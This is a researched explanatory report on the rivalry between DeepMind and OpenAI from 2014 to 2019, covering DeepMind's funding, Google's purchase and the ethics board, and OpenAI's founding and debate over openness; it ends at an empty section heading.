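# Google's purchase of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI: AI rivalry before the investment boom, 2014–2019

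## What did AI labs and their funding look like before 2014?

DeepMind and OpenAI are laboratories that set out to build artificial intelligence (AI) as capable as a human. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. In December 2015 a group that included Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, founded OpenAI in San Francisco, largely to keep Google from building such AI first. The two labs became rivals years before investors began putting large sums into AI, so their early history can help show how much rivalry between AI labs depends on plentiful investment.

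### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It did not exist in 2010. A chess program could beat a grandmaster but do nothing else. DeepMind's founders wanted a machine that could do anything the brain could do, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on interviews with more than 80 people.

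DeepMind and OpenAI both built their systems on neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function, loosely modeled on the cells of the brain, that turns an input (such as the pixels of a photograph) into an output (such as the word "dog"). It consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train the network, engineers give it an example, measure how wrong its answer is, adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this with a huge number of examples. The network learns to recognize a dog from these examples rather than from rules written by a person. When the network has many layers, researchers call the method deep learning. Deep learning takes a lot of compute, or processing power, which a lab buys as chips or rents from a cloud company.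 Compute and salaries are an AI lab's main expenses.

In this report, a race is a rivalry in which each side speeds up, spends more or becomes less cautious because of what the other is doing or may do. Two labs working on the same problem at the same time count as racing only if there is some sign that one changed its conduct because of the other.

The money for this work came in three forms. Investor capital comes from outsiders who expect a financial return, usually through shares in the lab. Donations bring the giver no financial return. Corporate funding comes from a parent company, which pays for its own lab out of its profits. The parent may well hope to gain from it, but the lab has only one backer to satisfy. DeepMind relied on investor capital until January 2014 and on corporate funding after that. OpenAI relied on donations until 2019.

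### The 2012 result and the Hinton auction

Neural networks date from the 1950s, and for decades they worked poorly. Most researchers had given up on them by the turn of the century, according to *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021), an extract from Metz's book on the field. Those who kept going often left the words "neural network" out of papers they submitted to journals. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, was one of the few who still expected neural networks to work, and for years the university turned down his request to hire a second professor to work on them with him.

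In the fall of 2012 Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, published a paper on a neural network that could recognize objects such as flowers, dogs and cars in photographs with an accuracy that had seemed out of reach. Researchers came to call the network AlexNet, after Krizhevsky. Any company with large stores of pictures, speech or text now had a reason to want the method. But the field had shunned neural networks for so long that perhaps a few dozen people knew how to make them work, so those people suddenly became very expensive to hire.

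Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese internet company Baidu, wrote to Hinton days after the paper came out, and within weeks a Baidu vice president offered $12 million to hire Hinton and the two students for a few years. Hinton asked whether he could look for other offers first, and Baidu agreed. He had realized that a big company would pay far more to acquire a business than to hire three academics, so he and the students founded DNNresearch, a company with no products and no plans to make any.

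In December 2012, Geoffrey Hinton auctioned DNNresearch, the company he had founded with two of his students. He ran the auction by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe during NIPS, an annual AI conference. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the two-year-old DeepMind, and Hinton didn't tell them who they were bidding against. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind offered its own shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, returned and left again. Baidu and Google were still raising their bids when Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, an average of nearly $15 million per person, because he wanted to work at Google.

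Metz's book extract and the later New York Times history agree on the four bidders and the price, but they differ on Microsoft. It left for good at about $22 million in the extract, while in the history it rejoined at $37 million before leaving for good. The history's figures come from documents detailing the auction. Metz contributed to both accounts, so they are not independent. Hinton had also signed contracts with Google, Microsoft and Baidu promising never to reveal whom he had talked to. The sale itself is not in doubt, because the University of Toronto announced it on March 12, 2013, in *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013).

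Metz likens the auction to a starting gun. The bidding fits the definition of a race in that each company offered more because another had just bid, but this happens in any auction and tells us little about how the companies would behave afterwards. Better evidence comes from Yu, who believes the bidding made Baidu's leadership understand how much deep learning would matter. The last two bidders were both large companies spending their own money. DeepMind, the only one of the four bidders that depended on investor capital, was the first to drop out.

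### DeepMind before Google

DeepMind was also the only bidder that existed to pursue AGI. Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had once been the second-best under-14 chess player in the world. He had met Legg at a neuroscience unit of University College London. Their company joined the British company register, Companies House, on September 23, 2010, as Friars 2022 Limited and dropped that name on November 15. The founders later said their mission was to "solve intelligence and use that to solve everything else."

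Few venture capitalists in 2010 would invest in a company with an aim like that and no business plan. Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and internet philosopher with a following among people who worried about the dangers of AI. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, and by his own account spent a year preparing for the meeting. Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund, invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), which made Thiel the first major investor. Thiel would have preferred the company to move to Silicon Valley, but the founders persuaded him to let them stay in London.

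*Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a blog post that reconstructs DeepMind's share ownership, puts the company's funding at £2 million in February 2011, £15 million between December 2011 and February 2012, and £25 million in 2013. The total is £42 million, or roughly $67 million at the exchange rates of the time. When Google bought the company, Business Insider's *What You Need To Know About The Stealth Startup* (2014) repeated a lower figure of $50 million from the news site Re/code, along with a staff of 50 to 75 and $23 million in cash. The higher total is probably closer to the truth because it comes from a round-by-round reconstruction whose dates match the share issues on file at Companies House.

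Besides Founders Fund, the main investors were Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Musk. Tallinn's fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The share counts below, as of the sale to Google, are from Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

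| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% |
| Everyone else, including Horizons Ventures and Tallinn | 6,358,011 | 38.8% |

According to the article's figures, Thiel's fund owned more of DeepMind than any one of the three founders, but less than the roughly 31% they held together. This contradicts its opening claim that the fund owned more than all three. The founders also kept control through the board, where they always held a majority, according to a DeepMind spokesperson. Two investors, Luke Nosek of Founders Fund and Tallinn, joined the board in the spring of 2011 and around the start of 2012 respectively, according to Companies House filings.

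By late 2012, Thiel had decided not to invest more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong forum review of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history, *The Infinity Machine*. The reviewer reasonably found "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for 2012, although that was the year of Hinton's result and the auction. DeepMind raised its largest round in 2013, but money was getting tight and Hassabis disliked how much time fundraising took.

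Musk met Hassabis around 2012 at a conference organized by Thiel's fund, and Hassabis then visited SpaceX. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk explained over lunch that he planned to settle Mars as a refuge from overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. Musk had not considered this danger, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind.

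In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had not been looking for a return. "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on," he said (Weiss 2014, *Elon Musk*). In the same interview he talked about the *Terminator* films and the need to make sure that AI had good outcomes, and Fortune (2017) later gave that worry as his reason for investing. His explanation deserves some caution because he gave it five months after the sale, when he had already made money on his shares. It does fit other facts fairly well. He broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run, and the stake brought him closer to the work without giving him any control over it. Whatever his motive, his money still counts as investor capital, because the shares entitled him to a return and he got one.

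In December 2013, DeepMind publicly showed what its investors had paid for when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s, from the pixels on the screen and the score. It combined a neural network with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behavior according to the resulting rewards.

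For any given screen *s*, the network estimated a value *Q(s, a)* for each possible joystick action *a*: the total future score the program could expect if it took that action and played well from then on. Mostly the program chose the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it chose one at random so as to find out about alternatives. After each action it received some reward *r* (often zero) and a new screen *s′*. If the estimates were right, the value of the action just taken would equal

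$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

that is, the points just won plus the value of the best next action, with γ a number slightly below one that makes distant points count for less. Training shifted the network's weights to shrink the gap between the two sides. The program also stored its past experience and trained on random samples from the store, so that the last few seconds of play did not dominate what it learned.

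With no instructions about any particular game, the same design outplayed people at Pong, Breakout and Enduro and did better than earlier programs at Seaquest, Beamrider and Q*bert. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, rates the step from raw pixels to actions as a major achievement. Gerald Tesauro had used a similar approach about twenty years earlier in TD-Gammon, a top-class backgammon program, and Mnih and colleagues thought that two decades of better hardware, together with modern networks, might take it further. The system was still a long way from AGI. The network had to learn each game from scratch, a few Atari games remained too hard for years, and success across a standard set of 57 came only in 2020. But one learning method had worked on several different tasks, which was more or less what DeepMind had promised its backers.

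### The corporate labs, and the boom that came later

By then the large technology companies had their own AI labs. Google engineers had started Google Brain in 2011, and it drew public attention in 2012 with a neural network that learned to recognize cats in YouTube videos. Google kept it separate from DeepMind until 2023, when it merged the two. In December 2013, Facebook announced that Yann LeCun, another veteran of neural networks, would run its new AI research lab. It made the announcement at the same annual conference where Hinton had held his auction a year before. Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind, as did Musk. Amazon had set up a lab too, under Ralf Herbrich, formerly of Microsoft Research and Facebook. Braun (2014), a machine-learning researcher, reviewed these moves on his blog the month Google bought DeepMind. He thought that companies had already invested heavily in the area,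 but never at such a price.

Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and other large technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, roughly four times as much as in 2010, according to an estimate from the data firm Quid published in The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016). The definition of an AI deal is loose, so the growth is more informative than the total.

Investor capital surged into AI labs after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 Anthropic, a lab that former OpenAI researchers had started two years earlier, accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Neither company owned the lab, so this counts as investor capital. Together, the two investments were about ninety times what DeepMind had raised in total as an independent company. The period from 2014 to 2019 ended almost three years before this boom began, although it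 includes OpenAI's first $1 billion from Microsoft, in 2019.

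## Why did Google buy DeepMind, and on what terms?

Google confirmed on January 26, 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, after the news site Re/code asked about it, but would not give the price. By then Google and Facebook had both been pursuing the lab for about a year, and its founders had been able to ask for safety promises as well as money.

### How the sale came about

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, he changed his mind when the big technology companies began competing for AI researchers. DeepMind had already lost to them at the Hinton auction. They could also make offers to DeepMind's own researchers, and the lab had no profits to match those offers.

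A rich owner would also free Hassabis from the fundraising that took up so much of his time, and would supply compute. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, points out that AGI will need computing power that only a few technology giants have, which gives Google leverage over Hassabis. Compute was probably a weaker reason to sell in 2014, when DeepMind's best-known program played Atari games.

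Three people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. If that date is right, DeepMind stayed independent for another year and raised its largest funding round in that time.

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, wanted DeepMind after he saw its program play Atari games. He may have first heard of the lab from Musk, who described it to him a few weeks after Hassabis had warned Musk about superintelligent machines, according to Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), an extract from a biography of Musk. According to the LessWrong book review of Mallaby's DeepMind history, Musk also bragged to Page about his investment, and this possibly played an important part in Google's decision to buy. Page led the deal himself, according to a Re/code report quoted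 in Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014).

The founders set two conditions. No one could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not agree to the conditions, according to Metz and colleagues. The review of Mallaby's book gives a different reason: after talking with Zuckerberg, Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both reasons may well be true, since a buyer who thought of AI as one promising product among several would have had little patience with limits on AGI or with years of research that produced nothing to sell.

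Tallinn, one of DeepMind's investors, also believed that Google's offer had not been the best financially. He told The Guardian three years after the sale that DeepMind took it partly because Google promised to set up the ethics board, but added that he had not known the details of the negotiations. The founders were well placed to choose a lower offer because they held a majority on DeepMind's board of directors.

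Musk heard about Google's plan at the end of 2013, and he and Nosek, the Founders Fund investor on DeepMind's board, tried to stop it. According to Isaacson, the two men tried to raise money for a rival deal. They also spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles, and Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI. Isaacson does not mention a price, so it is unclear whether Musk ever made a firm offer. The review of Mallaby's book says that Musk tried to buy DeepMind and turned against Hassabis after losing to Google. Mallaby apparently says little about why DeepMind refused him, but one obvious difficulty is that Musk, unlike Google, still had to find the money.

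### The price

A Google spokeswoman confirmed the deal but said the company was "not commenting beyond that for now," according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Press reports of the price therefore relied on unnamed sources, and they disagreed from the first day. Re/code reported $400 million. *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK's DeepMind* (Preimesberger, 2014) gave the same figure and said Google had paid in cash. The Information, a technology news site, reported more than $500 million. AFP gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, as did a Fortune article the following week, *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014). Three years later The Guardian put the price at £400 million, about $660 million at the early 2014 exchange rate. Metz and colleagues put it at $650 million in 2023.

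Accounts of DeepMind's size also varied. Kopytoff reported around 50 employees and Preimesberger 75. The table shows each price per employee and as a share of the $56.5 billion in cash that Google held at the time.

| Reported price | Source | Per employee (staff of 50) | Per employee (staff of 75) | Share of Google's cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Re/code, quoted by Payne; Preimesberger | $8 million | $5.3 million | 0.7% |
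| $400–500 million | AFP; Kopytoff | $8–10 million | $5.3–6.7 million | 0.7–0.9% |
| More than $500 million | The Information | over $10 million | over $6.7 million | over 0.9% |
| £400 million (about $660 million) | The Guardian | $13.2 million | $8.8 million | 1.2% |
| $650 million | Metz and colleagues | $13 million | $8.7 million | 1.2% |

The best-supported figure is $650 million. It comes from reporters who had years to check it and spoke to many of the people involved, while the lower figures date from the first days after the news broke. It is also compatible with The Information's "more than $500 million." The Guardian's £400 million is weaker support, because the newspaper attributed it only to earlier reports and someone could have put the wrong currency sign in front of Re/code's $400 million. The figures may also differ because some sources left out payments that depended on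 staff staying at Google. Buyers of small technology companies often make such payments, but none of these accounts breaks the price down.

Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, almost ten times what investors had put into the company since 2010. If every share fetched the same price, the three founders' shares were worth about $200 million together, and Musk's 3.1% was worth about $20 million, four times the $5 million that Isaacson says he invested. The sum was modest for Google. Two weeks earlier it had agreed to pay about five times as much, $3.2 billion, for Nest Labs, which already had a product on sale, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits.

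### Scarce talent or a race?

Re/code's sources called the purchase "in large part" a way to acquire talent, and much of the evidence supports them. DeepMind had no commercial product, but its staff had the rare skill of making neural networks work. Google paid about $13 million for each of DeepMind's 50 employees, a little less than the nearly $15 million per person it had paid for Hinton and his two students. Google was also buying other companies, and Preimesberger counted DeepMind as its ninth robotics-related acquisition in nine months, a list that included the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Buying on this scale looks more like a broad bet on a technology than a response to any one competitor.

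Google could also expect to use DeepMind's methods in its existing products. Kopytoff thought they might improve search results, make advertisements more relevant, and help tag photos and recognize speech. These commercial reasons would have applied even if no other company had wanted the lab.

Yet Kopytoff also described AI as "a new arms race in the Internet industry." Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook all had large AI projects, and Kopytoff took DeepMind's price as a sign of how much companies would spend to keep up. Jan Dawson, a technology analyst quoted in the same article, thought AI would help Google stay ahead of its competitors even if no one could ever trace any profit to it.

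Kopytoff and Dawson were judging the deal from outside. People closer to it have offered little evidence that Google was racing, in the sense of acting differently because of Facebook. As far as anyone has reported, Page became interested because of Musk and the Atari demonstration. Facebook's interest may have made Google move faster or pay more, but that claim does not appear in these accounts, and Google won with a lower offer. It did so partly by accepting two restrictions that Facebook had refused, so in this case competition between the buyers led to more caution, at least on paper.

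There is better evidence that DeepMind itself was under the pressure of a race. Hassabis considered independence a safety measure, but he gave it up because larger companies were competing for the researchers he needed. By his own standard, then, competition made his lab less cautious. The money behind that pressure came from companies like Google and Baidu. Investor capital mattered mainly because DeepMind had so little of it. With more, DeepMind might have been able to keep its staff and stay independent for longer, although it would then have owed its investors a return.

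### The ethics board

On the day the deal became known, two people familiar with it leaked to The Information that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to make sure no one abused the technology. The companies did not confirm this when Google announced the purchase, but senior people at DeepMind later did.

The board first met on August 14, 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk was a member, and had quarreled with Page about the dangers of AI weeks before. According to Isaacson, the others present included Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. DeepMind's founders had asked for an independent board, but Page and Schmidt ran the company it was supposed to oversee.

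Isaacson calls this the board's "first and only" meeting and reports that Musk came away thinking the whole thing was worthless. Musk is not a neutral witness, since he had tried to prevent the sale and helped found a competitor within four months of the meeting. The competing lab may also explain why the board did not meet again. Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board too, and DeepMind could hardly keep discussing its most sensitive plans with people backing another lab.

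Hassabis gave a more positive account. At a January 2016 press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, The Guardian asked him whether he would make any information about the board public. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. He described it as an internal body that dealt with confidential matters. He said its purpose for the moment was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet. His answers are consistent with the board having met once.

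A year later DeepMind still refused to tell The Guardian who was on the board or what it discussed, or to confirm that it had officially met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, defended the silence because he thought that, on long-term questions like the board's, working well mattered more than working quickly. He also said he could think of no other small group that had joined a large company and set up a way to oversee how that company used its inventions.

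The secrecy was a choice, though, because DeepMind openly ran a second board, which oversaw its health work, including partnerships with National Health Service hospitals in Britain. That board first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Suleyman said they would be unpaid and free to speak publicly about DeepMind's work. Outsiders had no comparable information about the board meant to oversee AGI, so they couldn't tell whether Google was keeping its promise.

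### Independence and the military pledge

DeepMind's founders also sought more independence from Google. One idea was to adopt a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. The talks failed, and in April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that they were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders had wanted outsiders to oversee AGI in 2014, but Hassabis said that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council.

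A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had discussed different structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support." (Alphabet is the parent company Google's founders created in 2015.) Google had indeed supported the lab by covering its large costs all along, but it could take back the autonomy it allowed. The review of Mallaby's book suggests that the lab's standing with the company's leaders had also weakened. Google's founders understood better where AI was heading, but they were no longer active enough to offset the nearer-term focus of Sundar Pichai, who had replaced Page as Google's chief executive in 2015.

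In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. The merger is a much clearer case of racing than the purchase was, because Google reorganized its laboratories to speed up their work after a rival had moved ahead.

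The ban on military use did not last either. Perrigo reported in 2025 that Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to militaries such as those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis told Perrigo that he had not compromised to get a chance at building AGI. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that democracies could no longer assume their values would win. He added that anyone could now download AI models nearly as good as the best ones, so holding back the more ordinary technology would achieve less than before. In his view, DeepMind's principles had not changed, because they had always required it to weigh benefits against risks.

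His arguments may be good reasons for a lab to work with governments in 2025, but they fit less well with the 2014 promise, which ruled out all military use as Metz and colleagues describe it. By 2026 Google had gone further and agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a post on the LessWrong forum. The post calls the fate of the 2014 condition "a cautionary tale" and discusses the resignation of Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to prevent the agreement.

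None of these accounts quotes the 2014 agreement, so the legal force of the two conditions is unclear. Whatever the wording, the founders had a practical problem after the sale because the promises bound Google, which now owned DeepMind, the party that had asked for them. The founders could object or resign, but they could no longer sell to someone else. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

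## Why was OpenAI founded?

On May 25, 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about starting an AI lab. Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first."

Altman suggested to Musk that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI," after the American program that built the first atomic bomb. He thought it could attract many of the top fifty or so people in the field. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, but the researchers would earn what they might have made at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

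### From the email to the announcement

Altman sent a fuller plan on June 24. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists it among the exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The lab would begin with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. Altman wanted it to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment," which he thought was the safest course because it spread power. Safety would be "a first-class requirement."

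Altman proposed five people to govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. To reduce their conflict of interest, the researchers would get shares in Y Combinator, whose value did not depend on what they built. Altman also thought whoever ran the team should probably not sit on the governing board.

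Musk replied the same day, "Agree on all." He accepted the plan for a competing lab seven weeks before he hosted DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX.

That summer Altman invited several AI researchers to dinner with Musk at the Rosewood, a hotel in Menlo Park, California. The guests included Greg Brockman, who had recently left the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, who had joined Google through the Hinton auction. Brockman wrote the next year that they discussed whether it was too late to start a lab with many of the best researchers, and that nobody could show it was impossible. Brockman and Sutskever went on to lead the new lab's work. The dinner turned Altman and Musk's plan into one that researchers might join. The only record of the conversation is what the guests remembered.

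In the fall, Altman and Musk argued about who would control the lab. In October Altman suggested a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, that would serve as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. On November 20 Altman proposed a nonprofit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on its board. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

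Musk did not want the lab to look like a subsidiary of Y Combinator. He also thought paying people partly in Y Combinator shares confused their incentives, and that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably work better. In another email that month, he favored an independent nonprofit that would eventually earn more than it spent and keep the surplus in reserve. His first idea for a name was "Freemind," which he called the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

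OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit research company with $1 billion in funding commitments. Altman had heard that morning that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff. That afternoon, Musk congratulated the team by email and told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well."

### The quarrel with Page

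On April 28, 2026, Musk told a federal court in Oakland, California, that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him a "specieist," someone who favors humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dated this conversation to 2015. Page had predicted that AI would create a utopia, and Musk thought he was not taking the dangers seriously.

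Metz and colleagues describe the same quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page told Musk that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that different kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources until the best one won. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. The argument grew heated, and Musk later called the insult "the last straw."

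If the quarrel took place in July, Musk got the order of events wrong in his testimony, because Altman had proposed the lab in May and Musk had agreed to the plan in June. In that case, the insult may have made Musk more willing to give money and time, but it cannot have started the project. Isaacson's biography dates the quarrel to 2013, which would fit Musk's attempt to stop Google from buying DeepMind later that year but leaves a long gap before OpenAI was founded. Musk and Page may well have had this argument more than once, since Musk has described staying at Page's house and talking late into the night about AI safety.

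The quarrel is still evidence of Musk's motives. He distrusted Page's judgment about the most important question AI raised, and Page controlled the company that owned DeepMind. Musk might have worried less about DeepMind under a different owner, but he also attacked DeepMind itself in emails from 2015 and 2016, so he probably objected to more than Page.

### Private reasons and public ones

The announcement did not mention Google or DeepMind. The table compares it with what Altman and Musk had written to each other.

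| Subject | In private emails, 2015 | In the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Someone other than Google should build AGI first (Altman, May) | No rival named |
| Purpose | Create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals (Altman, June) | Advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole |
| Sharing | The board must approve the release of dangerous technology (Altman, November) | Researchers "strongly encouraged" to publish, and any patents shared with the world |
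| Profit | An independent nonprofit, or an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it (Musk, November) | A nonprofit with no need to generate a financial return |

Both columns include the view that no single group should control AGI. The announcement said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and as widely distributed as possible, which is close to what Altman had proposed in June. Musk saw keeping AGI from Google and benefiting humanity as nearly the same goal. In April 2016, after a reporter asked about Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Musk's fears were hysterical, Musk wrote to an aide that no one company or person should control AI's power, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

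Altman's June plan and the announcement differ mainly on the aim of being first. Altman planned to build the first general AI, with five people deciding how to use it when the right course was unclear. Readers of the announcement would have learned that OpenAI wanted to be a leading research institution, but not that its founders hoped to reach AGI before a particular company.

The founders also wrote the announcement to recruit researchers. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman on December 8, while the two were exchanging drafts. The founders were asking researchers to accept less money than Google or Facebook would pay, and an appealing mission was most of what they could offer instead. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. He added that this was the best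 way to become a leading lab. These practical aims don't make the public reasons insincere, but they make the announcement weak evidence of which reasons mattered most to the founders.

Altman's May email has a similar problem. He was seeking support from a man who had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, so he had good reason to put Google first, whatever his own view. The evidence about Musk is stronger because he expressed his worry in messages where he had nobody to persuade. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should offer whatever pay it took to get the best people. Beating DeepMind evidently mattered more to him than OpenAI's legal form. That December he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake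 because it reduced the sense of urgency.

OpenAI was competing with Google and DeepMind from the start. Its founders set up the lab and raised staff pay because of what those companies might do. They used donations, and had not yet promised any investor a return.

### The argument over openness

Critics argued that OpenAI might make the danger worse. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published *Should AI Be Open?* on December 17, 2015, six days after the announcement. He worried about a "hard takeoff," in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that nobody has time to respond. If such a system is also hard to control, a careful lab will need time to make its AI safe, but once everyone has the same designs, the least careful group can skip that work and finish first. Alexander granted that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, openness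 made sense because it would keep one owner from gaining too much power.

On January 2, 2016, Musk received an email making a similar objection from a sender whose name is redacted in the court copy. The sender said that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world, linked to Alexander's post, and asked for Musk's counterarguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

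Sutskever answered within the hour. He fairly summarized the objection that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He did not dispute it. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results. It was "totally OK to not share the science," he wrote. He still favored sharing everything in the short and possibly the medium term, giving recruitment as the reason. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

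The founders had planned for secrecy before anyone objected, so this was not a retreat from the announcement three weeks earlier. Altman had suggested the "second key" in October and the board's veto in November. The founders did not hide the idea entirely. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine, saying that OpenAI would give away its research for now but might not immediately share a dangerous technology. The public did not hear how far recruitment explained the openness.

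Brockman's draft also contained the founders' best argument for distributing AI widely, which was that many AI agents with about the same capabilities can keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if no system pulls far ahead of the others, as one would in a hard takeoff. The disagreement with Alexander was therefore partly about how fast AI would improve, which nobody could settle in 2016.

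Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had written *Superintelligence*, examined the effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished several things a lab might be open about, including its source code, scientific results, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, since more people could use the results. He worried most about openness in the period when advanced AI was close.

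If the leading lab is a year ahead, it can take a safety measure that delays it by six months and still finish first. If publication lets the second lab catch up to within three months, the same delay would put the leader behind. Openness about code and science can thus make safety incompatible with winning, even if everyone in the leading lab would prefer to be careful. Bostrom saw more benefit in openness about safety methods and goals, which could help other labs avoid accidents or reassure them about the leader's intentions. He also thought sharing could still prevent a monopoly and let outsiders study the risks, and he did not conclude that labs should simply publish or keep quiet.

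Bostrom's argument is more useful than a general case for or against openness because it explains why the right policy might change over time. It also broadly supports Sutskever's plan to publish early and hold back later. But somebody has to decide when to start holding back, and a lab that is trying to win has commercial and competitive reasons to stop sharing as well as safety reasons. Outsiders would have trouble telling which of these reasons led to the decision.

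Openness was also hard to reconcile with the aim of beating Google to AGI, because publishing gave OpenAI's discoveries to a competitor with far more compute. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had since moved to Tesla, made this point to Musk in early 2018. He wrote that a lab that could not seriously compete but kept publishing might be helping Google for free, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. But publishing also helped OpenAI attract researchers who wanted credit for their work. In 2015 that was probably more useful than secrecy, since the lab had not yet produced anything.

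### The lawsuit as evidence

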